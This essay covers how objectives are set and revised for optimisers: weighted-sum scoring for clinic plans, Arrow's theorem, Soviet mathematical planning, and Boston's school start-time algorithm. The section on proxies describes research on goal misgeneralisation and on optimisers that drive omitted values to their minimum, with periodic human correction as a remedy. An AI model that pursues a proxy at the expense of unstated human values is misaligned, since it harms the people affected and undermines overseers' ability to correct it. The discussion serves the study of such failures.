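# Setting and governing the objectives of AI optimisation and planning systems

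## What it means to set an objective for an optimiser

An optimiser is a procedure that searches many possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated objective. Airlines use optimisers to assign crews to flights, and delivery firms use them to route vans. An optimiser, its data and its users form a planning system if they produce a plan for allocating resources or scheduling actions. The objective is whatever somebody tells the system to pursue.

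Mathematicians and engineers have been improving search methods since the 1940s, and search is now very fast. But a person or an institution still has to set the objective, which means deciding what counts, putting it into numbers or words, taking responsibility for it, and changing it when it turns out to be wrong. Institutions do this through meetings, votes and arguments, and it is not clear that they can keep pace as large optimisers become technically feasible.

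### Two plans for a network of clinics

Suppose a health authority is redrawing its network of clinics and wants to save money and improve access. Plan A saves 10 million and puts 60% of residents within an hour of a clinic. Plan B saves 4 million and reaches 85%. Neither plan is better on both counts, so an optimiser cannot choose between them until somebody supplies more information.

People usually give an optimiser its objective as an objective function, a formula that scores plans. The most common kind is a weighted sum. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a handbook for British civil servants, gives it as V = (v1 × w1) + (v2 × w2) + … Each v is the number of points a plan earns on one goal, and each w is that goal's weight relative to the others. The weights add up to 1. Raw figures such as millions and percentages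 cannot be added together directly, so each goal also needs a rating scale, a rule that converts the raw figure into points before weighting.

Suppose the authority divides savings by 10 million and leaves the share of residents unscaled. With a weight of w on savings and 1 − w on the share of residents, Plan A scores w + 0.6(1 − w) and Plan B scores 0.4w + 0.85(1 − w). Plan A scores higher when 0.6w is larger than 0.25(1 − w), that is, when w is above about 0.29.

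If an analyst instead divides savings by 20 million, perhaps because they think no plan could save more, the threshold moves to about 0.45, even though the clinics and everyone's views are the same. Because a weight has meaning only relative to its rating scale, an authority that had settled on a weight of 0.4 would choose Plan A on the first scale (0.76 to 0.67) and Plan B on the second (0.59 to 0.56).

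The exchange rate stays the same when the scale changes. Plan A saves 6 million more but reaches a share of residents 25 percentage points smaller, so at either threshold the authority values one percentage point of access at 240,000. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this kind of quantity a value trade-off, meaning how much extra achievement on one objective is needed to make up for a shortfall on another. It is much better to ask people about value trade-offs than about weights.

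The British government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) recommends swing weighting, in which people compare the gap between the worst and best options on each goal. It rules out simply asking people how important each goal is. In its example, a family buying a car cares a great deal about safety, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to separate the cars. For the clinics, the question becomes whether the extra 6 million matters more than the extra 25 points, and the threshold is exactly 0.5.

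The authority also has to ask for the weights again whenever the range of a scale changes. Suppose someone adds a third plan that saves nothing and reaches 90%. The scales now run from 0 to 10 million and from 60% to 90%. If the authority keeps an earlier weight of 0.55 on savings, Plan B overtakes Plan A, although neither has changed and the new plan ranks last.

Small changes of weight can matter as well. In the official guidance's own illustration, four criteria carry weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15%, and the leading option beats the runner-up by 85 to 78.5. Shift the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10% and it loses by 82.5 to 83. (One table in the guidance gives the runner-up 40 points on the first criterion and the next table gives it 80. At 40 it would have stayed second under both sets of weights, so a slip in copying can do as much as a change of values.)

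Some requirements can be kept out of the sum and set as constraints, which every acceptable plan must meet whatever its score. If the authority insists that 70% of residents live within an hour of a clinic, Plan A is ruled out. Before anyone has picked a weight, a computer can also discard any plan that another plan beats on every goal. For example, it can discard a plan that saves 3 million and reaches 80% of residents, because Plan B does better on both. The plans that remain, where no goal can improve without another getting worse, form the trade-off curve, also known as the Pareto frontier.

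With the straight-line scales above, some plans on the curve do not win under any weight. For example, neither A nor B beats a compromise that saves 7 million and reaches 70% on both goals, but no weight selects it because it falls short of the halfway point between A and B (7 million and 72.5%). Rating scales need not be straight lines, though, and whoever sets their shape decides which compromises can win. In the Government Analysis Function's example, raising a call centre's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. If the savings scale also flattened, so that 4, 7 and 10 million earned 0.55, 0.85 and 1, the compromise would win for weights between a third and 0.4.

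The weighted sum also assumes that the trade-off between any two goals does not depend on a third. Government Analysis Function offers a practical test: if people answer a question about trade-offs with "it depends", the assumption has probably failed. (It would also keep money out of the sum altogether and set it against the benefits afterwards. The clinic example puts it in to keep things short.)

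### Four tasks

Producing and maintaining the clinic formula involves four jobs. Someone must choose the goals, in this case money and travel time rather than waiting times, and someone must translate them into measurable quantities, scales and weights. Someone with the standing to do so must then authorise the result, and someone must revise it later. The first two jobs make up specifying an objective, and the last two are part of governing it, which also includes deciding who may change it and checking its effects.

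Technical staff often choose goals while believing they are only translating them. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, describe a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will cost public services the most in the coming year, so that the county can house them first. Cost may well correlate with need, but young people may cost little now and suffer more over the long run, and women, immigrants and minorities may cost less for reasons unrelated to how much help they need. If officials have not decided whether to prioritise cost or need before the modelling starts, the modellers make that choice when they pick the variable to predict. Levy and colleagues also see a benefit in writing a formula, which can make a vague policy concrete enough to debate.

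Authorising usually involves delegation, which means handing all or part of a decision to others within stated limits. In the British handbook, a commissioner owns the question, a chosen group of "decision stakeholders" supply the preferences, and an independent reviewer checks the work. An analyst draws out the preferences through structured questions (preference elicitation), normally in a workshop where people exchange reasons and may change their minds (deliberation). The official guidance sets aside at least half a day for all but the simplest workshops, which is not much time. The guidance also does not settle whether the participants had any right to decide for the residents.

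The residents will not agree with one another, and a theorem limits how their preferences can be combined. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. He required a rule to work whatever rankings people hold, to put one option above another if everybody does, and to order any two options based only on how people rank those two. He proved that the only rules meeting all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else thinks.

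Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. For example, three districts of equal size might disagree over Plan A, Plan B and a compromise. The first ranks A above the compromise and the compromise above B. The second prefers the compromise, then B, then A, and the third prefers B, then A, then the compromise. Two districts favour A over the compromise, two favour the compromise over B, and two favour B over A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

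Arrow's theorem does not prove that a public cannot have an objective, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. Majority rule works when there are only two plans. It also works when everyone's views line up along one dimension, so that each person has a favourite level of spending and likes a plan less the further it lies from that level. Arrow's proof also covers only rankings. It no longer applies if people say how strongly they feel and someone is prepared to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, though such comparisons are contested. The theorem does imply that no rule for combining rankings is beyond objection. Two reasonable rules can produce different objectives from the same residents' rankings, so the rule itself needs authorising.

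### A wrong objective, or a right one that the system does not pursue

When Stanford Medical Center distributed its first Covid-19 vaccines, its system put high-level administrators ahead of frontline workers, and staff blamed a "very complex algorithm". The fault lay in the objective, because the algorithm, as Levy and colleagues point out, had faithfully applied the rules that decision-makers gave it.

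A system can also have the right objective and still perform badly. A clinic planner could have the right formula but produce a poor plan because the road data are ten years old or the search stopped too early. A machine-learning system can come out of training pursuing something that accompanied the objective in its training examples, a fault researchers call goal misgeneralisation. These failures can look like the result of a bad objective from outside, but engineers can repair a faulty search on their own, whereas a bad objective has to go back to the people with authority over it. Blaming the algorithm is convenient for anyone who would rather not reopen the decision about the objective.

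### Why proxies fail under strong optimisation

People want to live within an hour of a clinic so that they can get treatment when they are ill. Travel time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Part of the reason is the number of options searched. Among ten plans drawn up by health officials, shorter travel times probably go with better care, because no official would propose a clinic without nurses. An optimiser that searches millions of plans will find some that include clinics without nurses, and if those clinics count towards the score, the plans will score well for their cost.

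*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models one version of this mathematically. The state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a minimum value. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The optimiser is given a proxy that rises with some attributes and omits the rest, a gap similar to the one economists study in incomplete contracts. The paper's first result is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above it, lowering that attribute slightly would free resources to increase an attribute in the proxy and raise the score, so the state could not have been the best one. In the clinics example, nurses' salaries use money that could have gone into savings or another site.

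The second result is that optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push human welfare below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. A cleverer algorithm does not prevent this. The result assumes a condition called compactness, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

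The philosopher Sven Neth thinks the theorem captures something real but uses the wrong condition. The example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* has two goods, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. The feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and total value is x + y. The best state has about 3.32 of each. Optimising x alone gives 4.25 of x and no y. That is a loss for anyone who started with 3 of each (a total of 6), but a small gain for anyone who started with 2 of each (a total of 4). Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not by itself guarantee that anyone ends up worse off than they started. It also excludes any welfare measure with a lowest possible value, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things get.

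Neth replaces this with a simpler condition: some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and any feasible world in which it hits the floor is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This seems right for clinics and nurses. But the result doesn't establish how soon the harm occurs, and it applies to an optimiser that actually reaches its maximum score. A weak search over a few sensible plans may never come close to an outcome where the omitted attribute hits its floor.

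An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a means to the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a constructed example in which the proxy gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate state and a large one for reaching the real goal. Reaching the goal commits the system to a very long time in an unrewarding state, so its average reward is higher if it stays in the intermediate state for ever. An authority that awarded points for opening clinics as well as for treating patients would take the same kind of risk.

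Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies. The first is to make the optimiser leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. They show that gains on a suitable proxy would then be real gains, but somebody would have to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. The second is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, a person looks at the world and points the optimiser at whatever matters most in its current state. This guarantees improvement for as long as some attributes matter more than others, if the optimiser wastes nothing and does not move too fast. If its top speed is ε and the interval between corrections is δ, the world can change by at most ε × δ before someone intervenes. That distance has to stay inside the region where the current proxy is still reliable, so a system that changes the world twice as fast needs correcting twice as often.

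Neth objects that choosing the new proxy requires knowing how much every attribute matters, and if people could measure that, they would hardly need proxies. His fallback is to stop when things get worse and then try a better proxy, which only requires knowing whether things are improving or worsening. Even that can be hard to tell, because effects arrive late and other causes also influence the results. An institution may also have legal reasons to continue even when things are getting worse.

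### Time to set and time to revise

Whether an objective is safe to use therefore depends partly on how quickly it can be corrected, and there are long-standing reasons to doubt that institutions will be quick. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and bodies that govern it, which leaves rules that fit the previous generation of machines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk-management standards for AI addressed narrow systems and came before general-purpose ones. Acting sooner does not fully solve the problem, because of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but slow and expensive to change once the harm is plain, because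 people have built so much around it. The clinic authority can rewrite its formula in an afternoon before the first run, but it has no experience of the results. Five years later it has that experience, but a new formula would affect leases, staff contracts and residents who chose their homes by the clinic map.

Two durations make the problem measurable. Time to set runs from an institution's decision to define an objective to the objective's first use. Time to revise runs from the first public sign that an objective is wrong to a change in it. A shorter duration is not necessarily better in either case, since a long time to set may consist of the deliberation that gives an objective its authority. Time to revise also understates how long a wrong objective was in use, because an optimiser may have been pursuing it for years before the first public sign of a problem.

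## Planning the Soviet economy by mathematics

The Soviet state tried to do for a whole economy what the clinic authority does for one network. Its planners issued production targets for ten years before a question about plywood led to a general method for calculating the best plan.

### From plywood to linear programming

In 1938 engineers from the Plywood Trust asked Leonid Kantorovich, a 26-year-old mathematician in Leningrad, how to divide different materials among veneer-cutting machines that worked at different speeds. According to Boldyrev and Düppe (2020), in *Programming the USSR*, he reported a general solution that October. He published a booklet on it in 1939. The English version, Kantorovich (1960), *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, starts with a simpler workshop problem.

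The workshop makes an item with two parts. In a day, each of its three milling machines can make 10 of the first part or 20 of the second. Each of its three turret lathes can make 20 or 30, and its one automatic lathe can make 30 or 80. If every machine makes both parts in equal numbers, the workshop finishes 77 items a day. If the turret lathes make only the first part, the automatic lathe makes only the second and the milling machines make some of each, it finishes 86.

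With more machines and parts, an engineer could not find the answer by eye, and the textbook approach could mean solving millions of systems of equations. Kantorovich instead assigned a number to each part, gave every machine the part for which its output times that number was largest, and adjusted the numbers until the parts came out in matching quantities. In the workshop, the right numbers are 2 for the first part and 1 for the second. Output times the number is then 40 for the first part and 30 for the second on a turret lathe, so it makes the first, and 60 and 80 on the automatic lathe, so it makes the second. On a milling machine it is 20 for both parts, so the machine can switch between them.

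Mathematicians now call this linear programming, which means maximising a weighted sum of quantities while keeping other weighted sums of them within limits. George Dantzig developed his own method for it in the United States in the 1940s, without knowing of Kantorovich's.

The state plan fixed the workshop's mix of products, which gave Kantorovich the objective of making as many complete sets as possible. Where the plan left the mix open, he maximised total value in roubles and took the value of each item as given.

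### What shadow prices depend on

Suppose a plant makes ploughs and stoves. A plough takes 1 unit of steel and 3 of labour, and a stove takes 2 of steel and 1 of labour. The plant has 40 units of steel and 60 of labour. If it makes x ploughs and y stoves, the limits are x + 2y ≤ 40 and 3x + y ≤ 60, and the objective is to maximise ax + by, where a and b are the values of one plough and one stove.

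| Value of a plough and a stove | Best plan (ploughs, stoves) | Score | Shadow price of steel | Shadow price of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 16, 12 | 28 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 and 1 | 20, 0 | 80 | 0 | 4/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 20 | 60 | 1.5 | 0 |

A shadow price is the amount by which the best score rises when the plant gets one more unit of a resource. In the first row the plant makes both goods and uses everything it has, so the steel and labour in each good must together be worth exactly what the good is worth. If p is the price of steel and q the price of labour, then p + 3q = 1 and 2p + q = 1, which gives 0.4 and 0.2. With 41 units of steel, the best plan is 15.8 ploughs and 12.6 stoves, and the score is indeed 28.4. (The arithmetic allows fractions of a stove.)

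In the second row the best plan uses only 20 of the 40 units of steel, so more steel adds nothing. One more unit of labour makes a third of a plough, worth 4/3. Both rows describe the same plant, with the same workers and steel, under different objectives. Prices can also change while the plan stays the same. If a plough is worth 2 and a stove 1, the plant should still make 16 ploughs and 12 stoves, but the price of steel falls to 0.2 and the price of labour rises to 0.6.

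Kantorovich called these prices "objectively determined valuations". His Nobel lecture, Kantorovich (1975), *Mathematics in Economics*, describes them as a way for local managers to judge their decisions from the point of view of the whole economy. A manager who sees steel priced at 0.4 can assess a new process without seeing the national plan. But the prices are calculated from the values assigned to ploughs and stoves, so they are only as objective as those values and cannot be used to choose them.

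### Four problems in one debate

Economists had been arguing since 1920 about whether a planned economy could have meaningful prices. Their debate conflates four problems: computing a plan, gathering the knowledge it needs, giving people a reason to report honestly and carry out the plan, and choosing its goal.

*AI and Economic Calculation* traces the debate to Otto Neurath, who argued in Vienna after the First World War that the war had shown central planning to be feasible, perhaps even without money. Ludwig von Mises replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that even if a socialist administration knew exactly which goods people needed most, it could not value the means of producing them. Nobody would trade machines or steel, so they would have no prices, and the administration could not tell whether a new railway was worth building.

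Linear programming partly answers Mises because it finds values for means of production without any trade, in this case 0.4 for steel and 0.2 for labour. Someone still has to supply the limits, the amount of steel in each stove, and the objective.

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37), the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board announce prices. Managers would pick the cheapest methods and expand output until one more unit cost as much as its price, and the board would then raise the price of anything that ran short. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange thought a computer could solve the equations that determine these prices in less than a second. He also recommended mathematical programming for long-term plans, and mentioned in passing that such plans might maximise the growth of national income.

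Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is mainly about how planners would get the information they need. If they knew everyone's preferences and all the available means, he wrote, only a problem of logic would remain. But much of that knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and it stays with the people on the spot. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, although most never learn why. A faster computer would help planners with the logic, but it would not collect the local knowledge they lack.

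People also need a reason to pass on what they know. A factory director who expects a high report to raise next year's target will understate what the factory can do. In *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*, Katsenelinboigen (1986), himself a participant, writes that supporters of optimal planning implicitly assumed accurate reporting. A group under A. Ya. Lerner tried to design rewards for honest reporting. Lerner lost his job after he said he wanted to emigrate to Israel, and little came of the work.

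Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) is the more useful book on the choice of goal. He argued that central planning requires far more agreement about what matters than any free society has. He compared people who agree to have a plan, but not on its ends, to travellers who commit to a journey together before choosing the destination. Mises had set this problem aside to make his point about prices, but Soviet mathematicians faced it when they tried to write the goal down.

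### The search for a criterion of optimality

In 1942 Kantorovich wrote up his method for the national economy, and a well-connected friend sent it to Gosplan, the state planning committee. Kantorovich later recalled a statistician objecting that "the fascist Pareto", after whom the Pareto frontier is named, had also talked about optimums. The official reply in 1944 was that Gosplan could make no practical use of the method.

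In 1954, after Stalin's death, a university official tried again, writing to the premier with a promise that the method would raise national output by at least 50 to 70%. Gosplan's economists answered that the valuations conflicted with the Marxist theory that labour creates value, and that the calculations would need too much information and computing power. But they accepted the method for freight and for cutting materials at local level, where there was little dispute about the objective. Kantorovich's book on the national economy came out in 1959, seventeen years after he wrote it.

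In 1963 the Academy of Sciences founded the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute (CEMI), which set out to design a "system for optimal functioning of the economy". Enterprises would follow prices derived from an optimal plan, and calculating those prices required a "criterion of optimality", an objective function for the entire country. *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE* (Ericson, 2018) dates the debate over the criterion to 1965–68 and describes three main candidates.

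Kantorovich sought to maximise production in proportions that political leaders had set. If they wanted equal numbers of ploughs and stoves, the plant above would make about 13.3 of each, some labour would stand idle, and only steel would have a price. Vasily Nemchinov, who had founded the laboratory from which CEMI grew, wanted an objective built on "rational, scientifically based norms", which would presumably specify how much of each good people ought to have. Viktor Volkonskii wanted one based on what users demanded, with market-like feedback. Viktor Novozhilov had earlier proposed minimising the labour needed to make a fixed list of final goods. Katsenelinboigen objects that this adds up different kinds of labour as if they were the same, and that it takes the list as given even though the list is a large part of what planners should decide.

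The candidates differ in who decides. Kantorovich's leaves the choice with political leaders, Nemchinov's gives much of it to experts, and Volkonskii's gives some of it to consumers. The dispute was therefore about power as well as mathematics, and the country's leaders did not want to share power. Katsenelinboigen thought they liked mathematical methods because these seemed to offer a more efficient economy without political reform.

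CEMI's economists never settled on a criterion that the government would use. In 1975 Kantorovich said that models described industry better than consumers' preferences, which made it hard to choose the objective function correctly. He said one can look for plans on the trade-off curve, strike a compromise among several criteria, or leave consumption to experts, but "too many 'can' mean that the problem is very far from solution."

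Gosplan rejected CEMI's optimal plans as forecasts at best, because a plan was supposed to be an order. It built its own model for 1976–90, with 18 sectors and a table of 260 by 260 products, but never worked the results into an actual plan. A lack of computing power cannot explain this, since by Kantorovich's account computers in 1975 could rapidly solve problems with tens or hundreds of thousands of variables. CEMI's project ran for more than twenty years, until it withered away during perestroika, but no national objective function ever came into use, so the time needed to set one cannot be measured.

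For the same reason, nobody found out how an optimal plan's objective would have gone wrong. The targets that factories actually used failed publicly. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories with targets in tonnes were making the heaviest chandeliers they could. The government did not make sales and profit the main indicators until 1965, so revising the targets took at least six years. Katsenelinboigen argues that even this reform was dangerous, because officials still set prices according to the labour theory of value, and profit at those prices was a poor guide to what was worth making.

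### A network that the ministries did not want

An optimal plan also needed data. Ericson counts more than 400 million basic norms, the figures for how much material each product should use. Many were deliberately optimistic to put pressure on factories. Because production was scattered among ministries, the official balances covered only about 60% of many critical goods.

Viktor Glushkov, who became director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev in 1962, wanted to collect and process such data through a national computer network called OGAS. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, the project began in 1962 and was refused funding in 1970. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames its failure on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, did not want the rival Central Statistical Administration to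 control the network, and he opposed the full plan when the Politburo considered it in October 1970. He had reason to worry, because whoever ran OGAS would have seen the figures that ministries used when bargaining over budgets and targets.

The ministries got their own computers instead. A Party congress did order the development of OGAS in 1971, and Ericson reports that almost 4,000 automated management systems were installed between 1966 and 1978, mostly for single enterprises, production processes and territories. They never became the national system Glushkov had in mind.

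Chile's socialist government tried something more modest. As FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026) recounts, the government invited the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to design Cybersyn, through which factories would send production data to a central operations room. Cybersyn was mainly for monitoring, so it did not need an objective function for the economy. The military coup of 1973 ended the project before anyone could judge it.

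### Would faster computers have been enough?

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) applies modern complexity theory to the computing problem. The work needed to solve a linear program grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. A planned economy might have some 12 million products, which is manageable on a good machine. But a usable plan must also specify where and when each product is needed. If that multiplies the number of variables by a thousand, the work grows about 30 billion times, and a calculation that took one minute would take roughly 60,000 years.

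The best reply is that an economy is far from a worst case. Most products use only a few inputs directly, so most entries in the input table are zero. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell had already argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that planners could use this to find a good approximate plan by repeated adjustment. Planners can also group similar products and leave the details to factories, though grouping loses some of the information that Hayek cared about. Markets do not solve the full problem exactly either, so it seems unfair to require planners to do so. These replies weaken Shalizi's estimate a good deal, but they do not address the other three problems.

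Shalizi thought that markets also involve a choice of goal. They respond to demand backed by money, so a rich person's whim can outweigh a poor person's need. He called this "just as much an implicit choice of values" as giving planners an objective function. In the plant example, a and b would depend partly on how much money the people who wanted ploughs and the people who wanted stoves had to spend.

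### What AI changes

Most of the recent argument about AI and planning concerns dispersed knowledge. According to a *Financial Times* passage reproduced by the Property and Freedom Society (2026), an AI with access to every transaction our devices record "would surely bury Hayek". Acemoglu (2023) had already suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the question. A column quoted in Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026) draws a similar lesson from *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig. Brynjolfsson himself worries that this ability to gather and store information could lead to an extreme concentration of economic and political power.

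The AI company Thinking Machines agrees with Hayek. In a statement that the blogger DBx (2026) quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*, it describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately held by the people who acquired it through their work. A preprint, *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, likewise argues that people who claim to have made Hayek obsolete misjudge what kind of knowledge large AI models have.

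Both sides are partly right. Anyone with access to a shipping company's software can now find a half-empty ship, so some of Hayek's examples are out of date. Records are much weaker evidence about things nobody has done yet, such as what an engineer would try if the price of steel doubled.

In a reply also published by the Property and Freedom Society, Saifedean Ammous argues that knowledge was never the main problem. Like Mises, he holds that profit and loss mean nothing without owners who bear them. This is partly a point about incentives. AI could catch a director who lies about a factory's capacity, but directors who know which data the system uses have a reason to distort them.

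AI could also speed up the computing, but it does not settle what the plan should aim for. Transaction records show what people bought with the money they had, so a planner who inferred a goal from them would give more weight to people with higher incomes, as the market does. A planner who wanted different weights would have to find them elsewhere, and someone would still need the authority to approve them.

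## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

A school district is small enough to agree on an objective. Soviet economists argued for years about one for a whole country, but none was ever put into use. In December 2017 Boston's school committee voted unanimously for a set of goals, and an optimiser used them to propose a new start time for each school. The district withdrew the plan two weeks later. In 2021 San Francisco changed the start times of all 133 of its schools with help from two of the researchers who had worked on Boston's plan.

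School start times affect transport costs because a bus can drop students at one school and then collect students for another that starts later. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains that Boston divided its schools in 1990 into groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were supposed to swap times every five years, but nobody enforced this, and most schools still had their 1990 times in 2017. Over 74% of high school students started before 8:00. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers, whose body clocks shift during puberty and keep them awake at night.

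### Routing the buses

Half of Boston's 55,000 students take a school bus. Planning the routes by hand took 10 people more than 3,000 hours, according to INFORMS's *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools* (2019), a page on the finalists for an operations research prize. In the winter of 2016 the district launched a national competition to find a better method. Dimitris Bertsimas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won it.

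Their algorithm first assigns students to stops within walking distance, using as few stops as it can. It then links each school's stops into bus trips in several different ways, some using fewer buses and others giving shorter rides. Next it picks one of these versions for each school, considering all the schools together so that as many buses as possible can go on from one school to another. Finally it gives each bus an itinerary for the day.

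Most of the improvement comes from choosing all the schools' route versions together. The routes that use the fewest buses for one school may be so long that none of those buses can reach a second school in time. In tests on 100 invented districts, allowing a choice of two versions per school instead of one reduced the number of buses by 20%.

The algorithm took about 30 minutes to route Boston's buses. Its plan needed 530 buses, compared with 650 in the manual plan. The district removed only 50 in the first year to keep the transition smooth. This saved about $5 million, and the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) reports that the money went back into classrooms. The objective was easy to agree on because everyone likes having fewer buses if rides and walks get no longer.

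### A formula for start times

Changing the start times could save more, but nobody can route every bus for every possible schedule, so the team needed a proxy for transport costs.

The proxy scores pairs of bus trips, and lower scores are better. A pair scores −1 if a bus can begin the second trip as soon as it finishes the first. The score rises linearly to 0 as the gap between the trips grows to a limit. With a limit of 40 minutes, for example, a 10-minute gap scores −0.75. A pair also scores 0 if the bus cannot reach the second trip in time. Adding the scores over all the trips of two schools gives a score for that pair of schools at that pair of start times.

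This proxy failed on its own, much as one would expect from Goodhart's law. Because it accounts for only two schools at a time, the schedules that scored best on it had too few schools starting early or late, which increased the number of buses. The team added a reward for spreading out start times, then tested the corrected proxy on invented districts by routing the buses and counting them.

The formula includes other goals in the same way. A penalty for a single school measures how undesirable a start time is for that school, such as 7:30 for a high school. A penalty for a pair of schools can stop two large high schools from letting out at the same time near the same station. The formula can also represent inequality between groups as the squared difference between their average penalties, because the square expands into terms for single schools and pairs of schools. The district chose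 the goals and their weights, and the optimiser minimises the weighted sum of all the penalties.

To find a good schedule, the computer can start from a random one, pick a school, move it to its best start time while the others stay put, and repeat until no single move helps. This local search can get stuck. Suppose one bus serves a high school at 7:30 and an elementary school at 8:30. Swapping their start times would let the teenagers sleep later and still require only one bus. But moving the high school alone would put both schools at 8:30 and require a second bus, so the search may never reach the swap. The team therefore searched from many random starting points and kept the best result, which helped more in their tests than moving several schools at once.

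The swap also shows why start times are contentious, since the younger children lose the hour in bed that the teenagers gain. For Boston as a whole, the team found a schedule that needed 450 buses, 15% fewer than the best routes for the existing times needed.

### Agreeing on four goals

To measure what people wanted, the district first asked parents and staff, in the autumn of 2016, to score every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 as a start time on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysis rescaled each person's answers so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. The district chose to give parents twice the weight of staff. Rescaling adjusts for differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes information about how much they care, so a parent who would lose a job over a 7:15 start counts the same as one who would merely dislike it.

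People's answers differed even within a single school. On the trade-off curve between satisfaction and transport, one more point of satisfaction could require dozens of extra buses and tens of millions of dollars. The district decided that average satisfaction was not a very meaningful goal, because any start time would have supporters and critics at every school.

The district looked for broader values instead. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman, reports that it held 17 community meetings and consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff in total. This produced four goals: having more high school students start after 8:00, having fewer elementary students finish after 4:00, giving priority to schools with many special education students, and redirecting transport savings to classrooms.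 The district also wanted to achieve all of them equitably. The MIT team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs among the goals, and the district picked one. Boston took a little over a year to set its objective, and the computer took about 30 minutes to produce a schedule.

### Two weeks in December

The school committee voted that all future start times should be chosen to optimise these criteria. The district released each school's new time the same month, to take effect the following autumn.

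The plan did very well by its own measures. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. Up to $18 million could go into classrooms. About 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. White students had previously been the best-served group, with only 39% starting in that window.

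But the plan also changed 84% of schools' start times, some by two hours or more. Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents with children of different ages faced up to three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 testified against the plan, and protesters at a committee meeting carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". On 22 December the district dropped the new times.

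On the same day, the *Boston Globe* ran an opinion piece by Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab. They argued that people should blame the political process that had set the priorities, not the algorithm. A month later, the MIT team showed them a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, although only about 15% of families in the school system are white. Ito wrote in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that he had come to think the plan was better overall than the start times it would have replaced.

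### Why the plan failed

There was plenty of consultation, but the 17 meetings were about general goals and, as The Regulatory Review points out, did not make clear how the changes would affect children's own schedules. A parent could want teenagers to sleep longer without knowing that their own seven-year-old would have to start school earlier as a result. Families also could not try out different priorities. The *Globe* later published a simulation that let readers do this, which Ito thinks would have been extremely useful from the start.

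People also cared about keeping their routines, but this was not one of the four goals. The MIT team's appendix lists limiting change among the options the team explored with the district, and shows that this requires only one more penalty per school in the formula. In the example of the two schools and one bus, a formula with no penalty for change will swap the schools' start times for any gain, however small. Bertsimas and colleagues write that Boston could reduce both early high school starts and late elementary finishes "at little to no cost", but this cannot have included the disruption to thousands of people's mornings.

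Someone would also have had to choose how the penalty for changing a school's start time grows with the size of the change. If the penalty is proportional to the hours moved, moving one school by two hours counts the same as moving four schools by half an hour each. Squaring the hours makes the penalty for the single large move four times as large (4 against 1), so the optimiser will spread the disruption out. Parents who objected to a school's start time moving from 9:30 to 7:15 would presumably have preferred the squared penalty.

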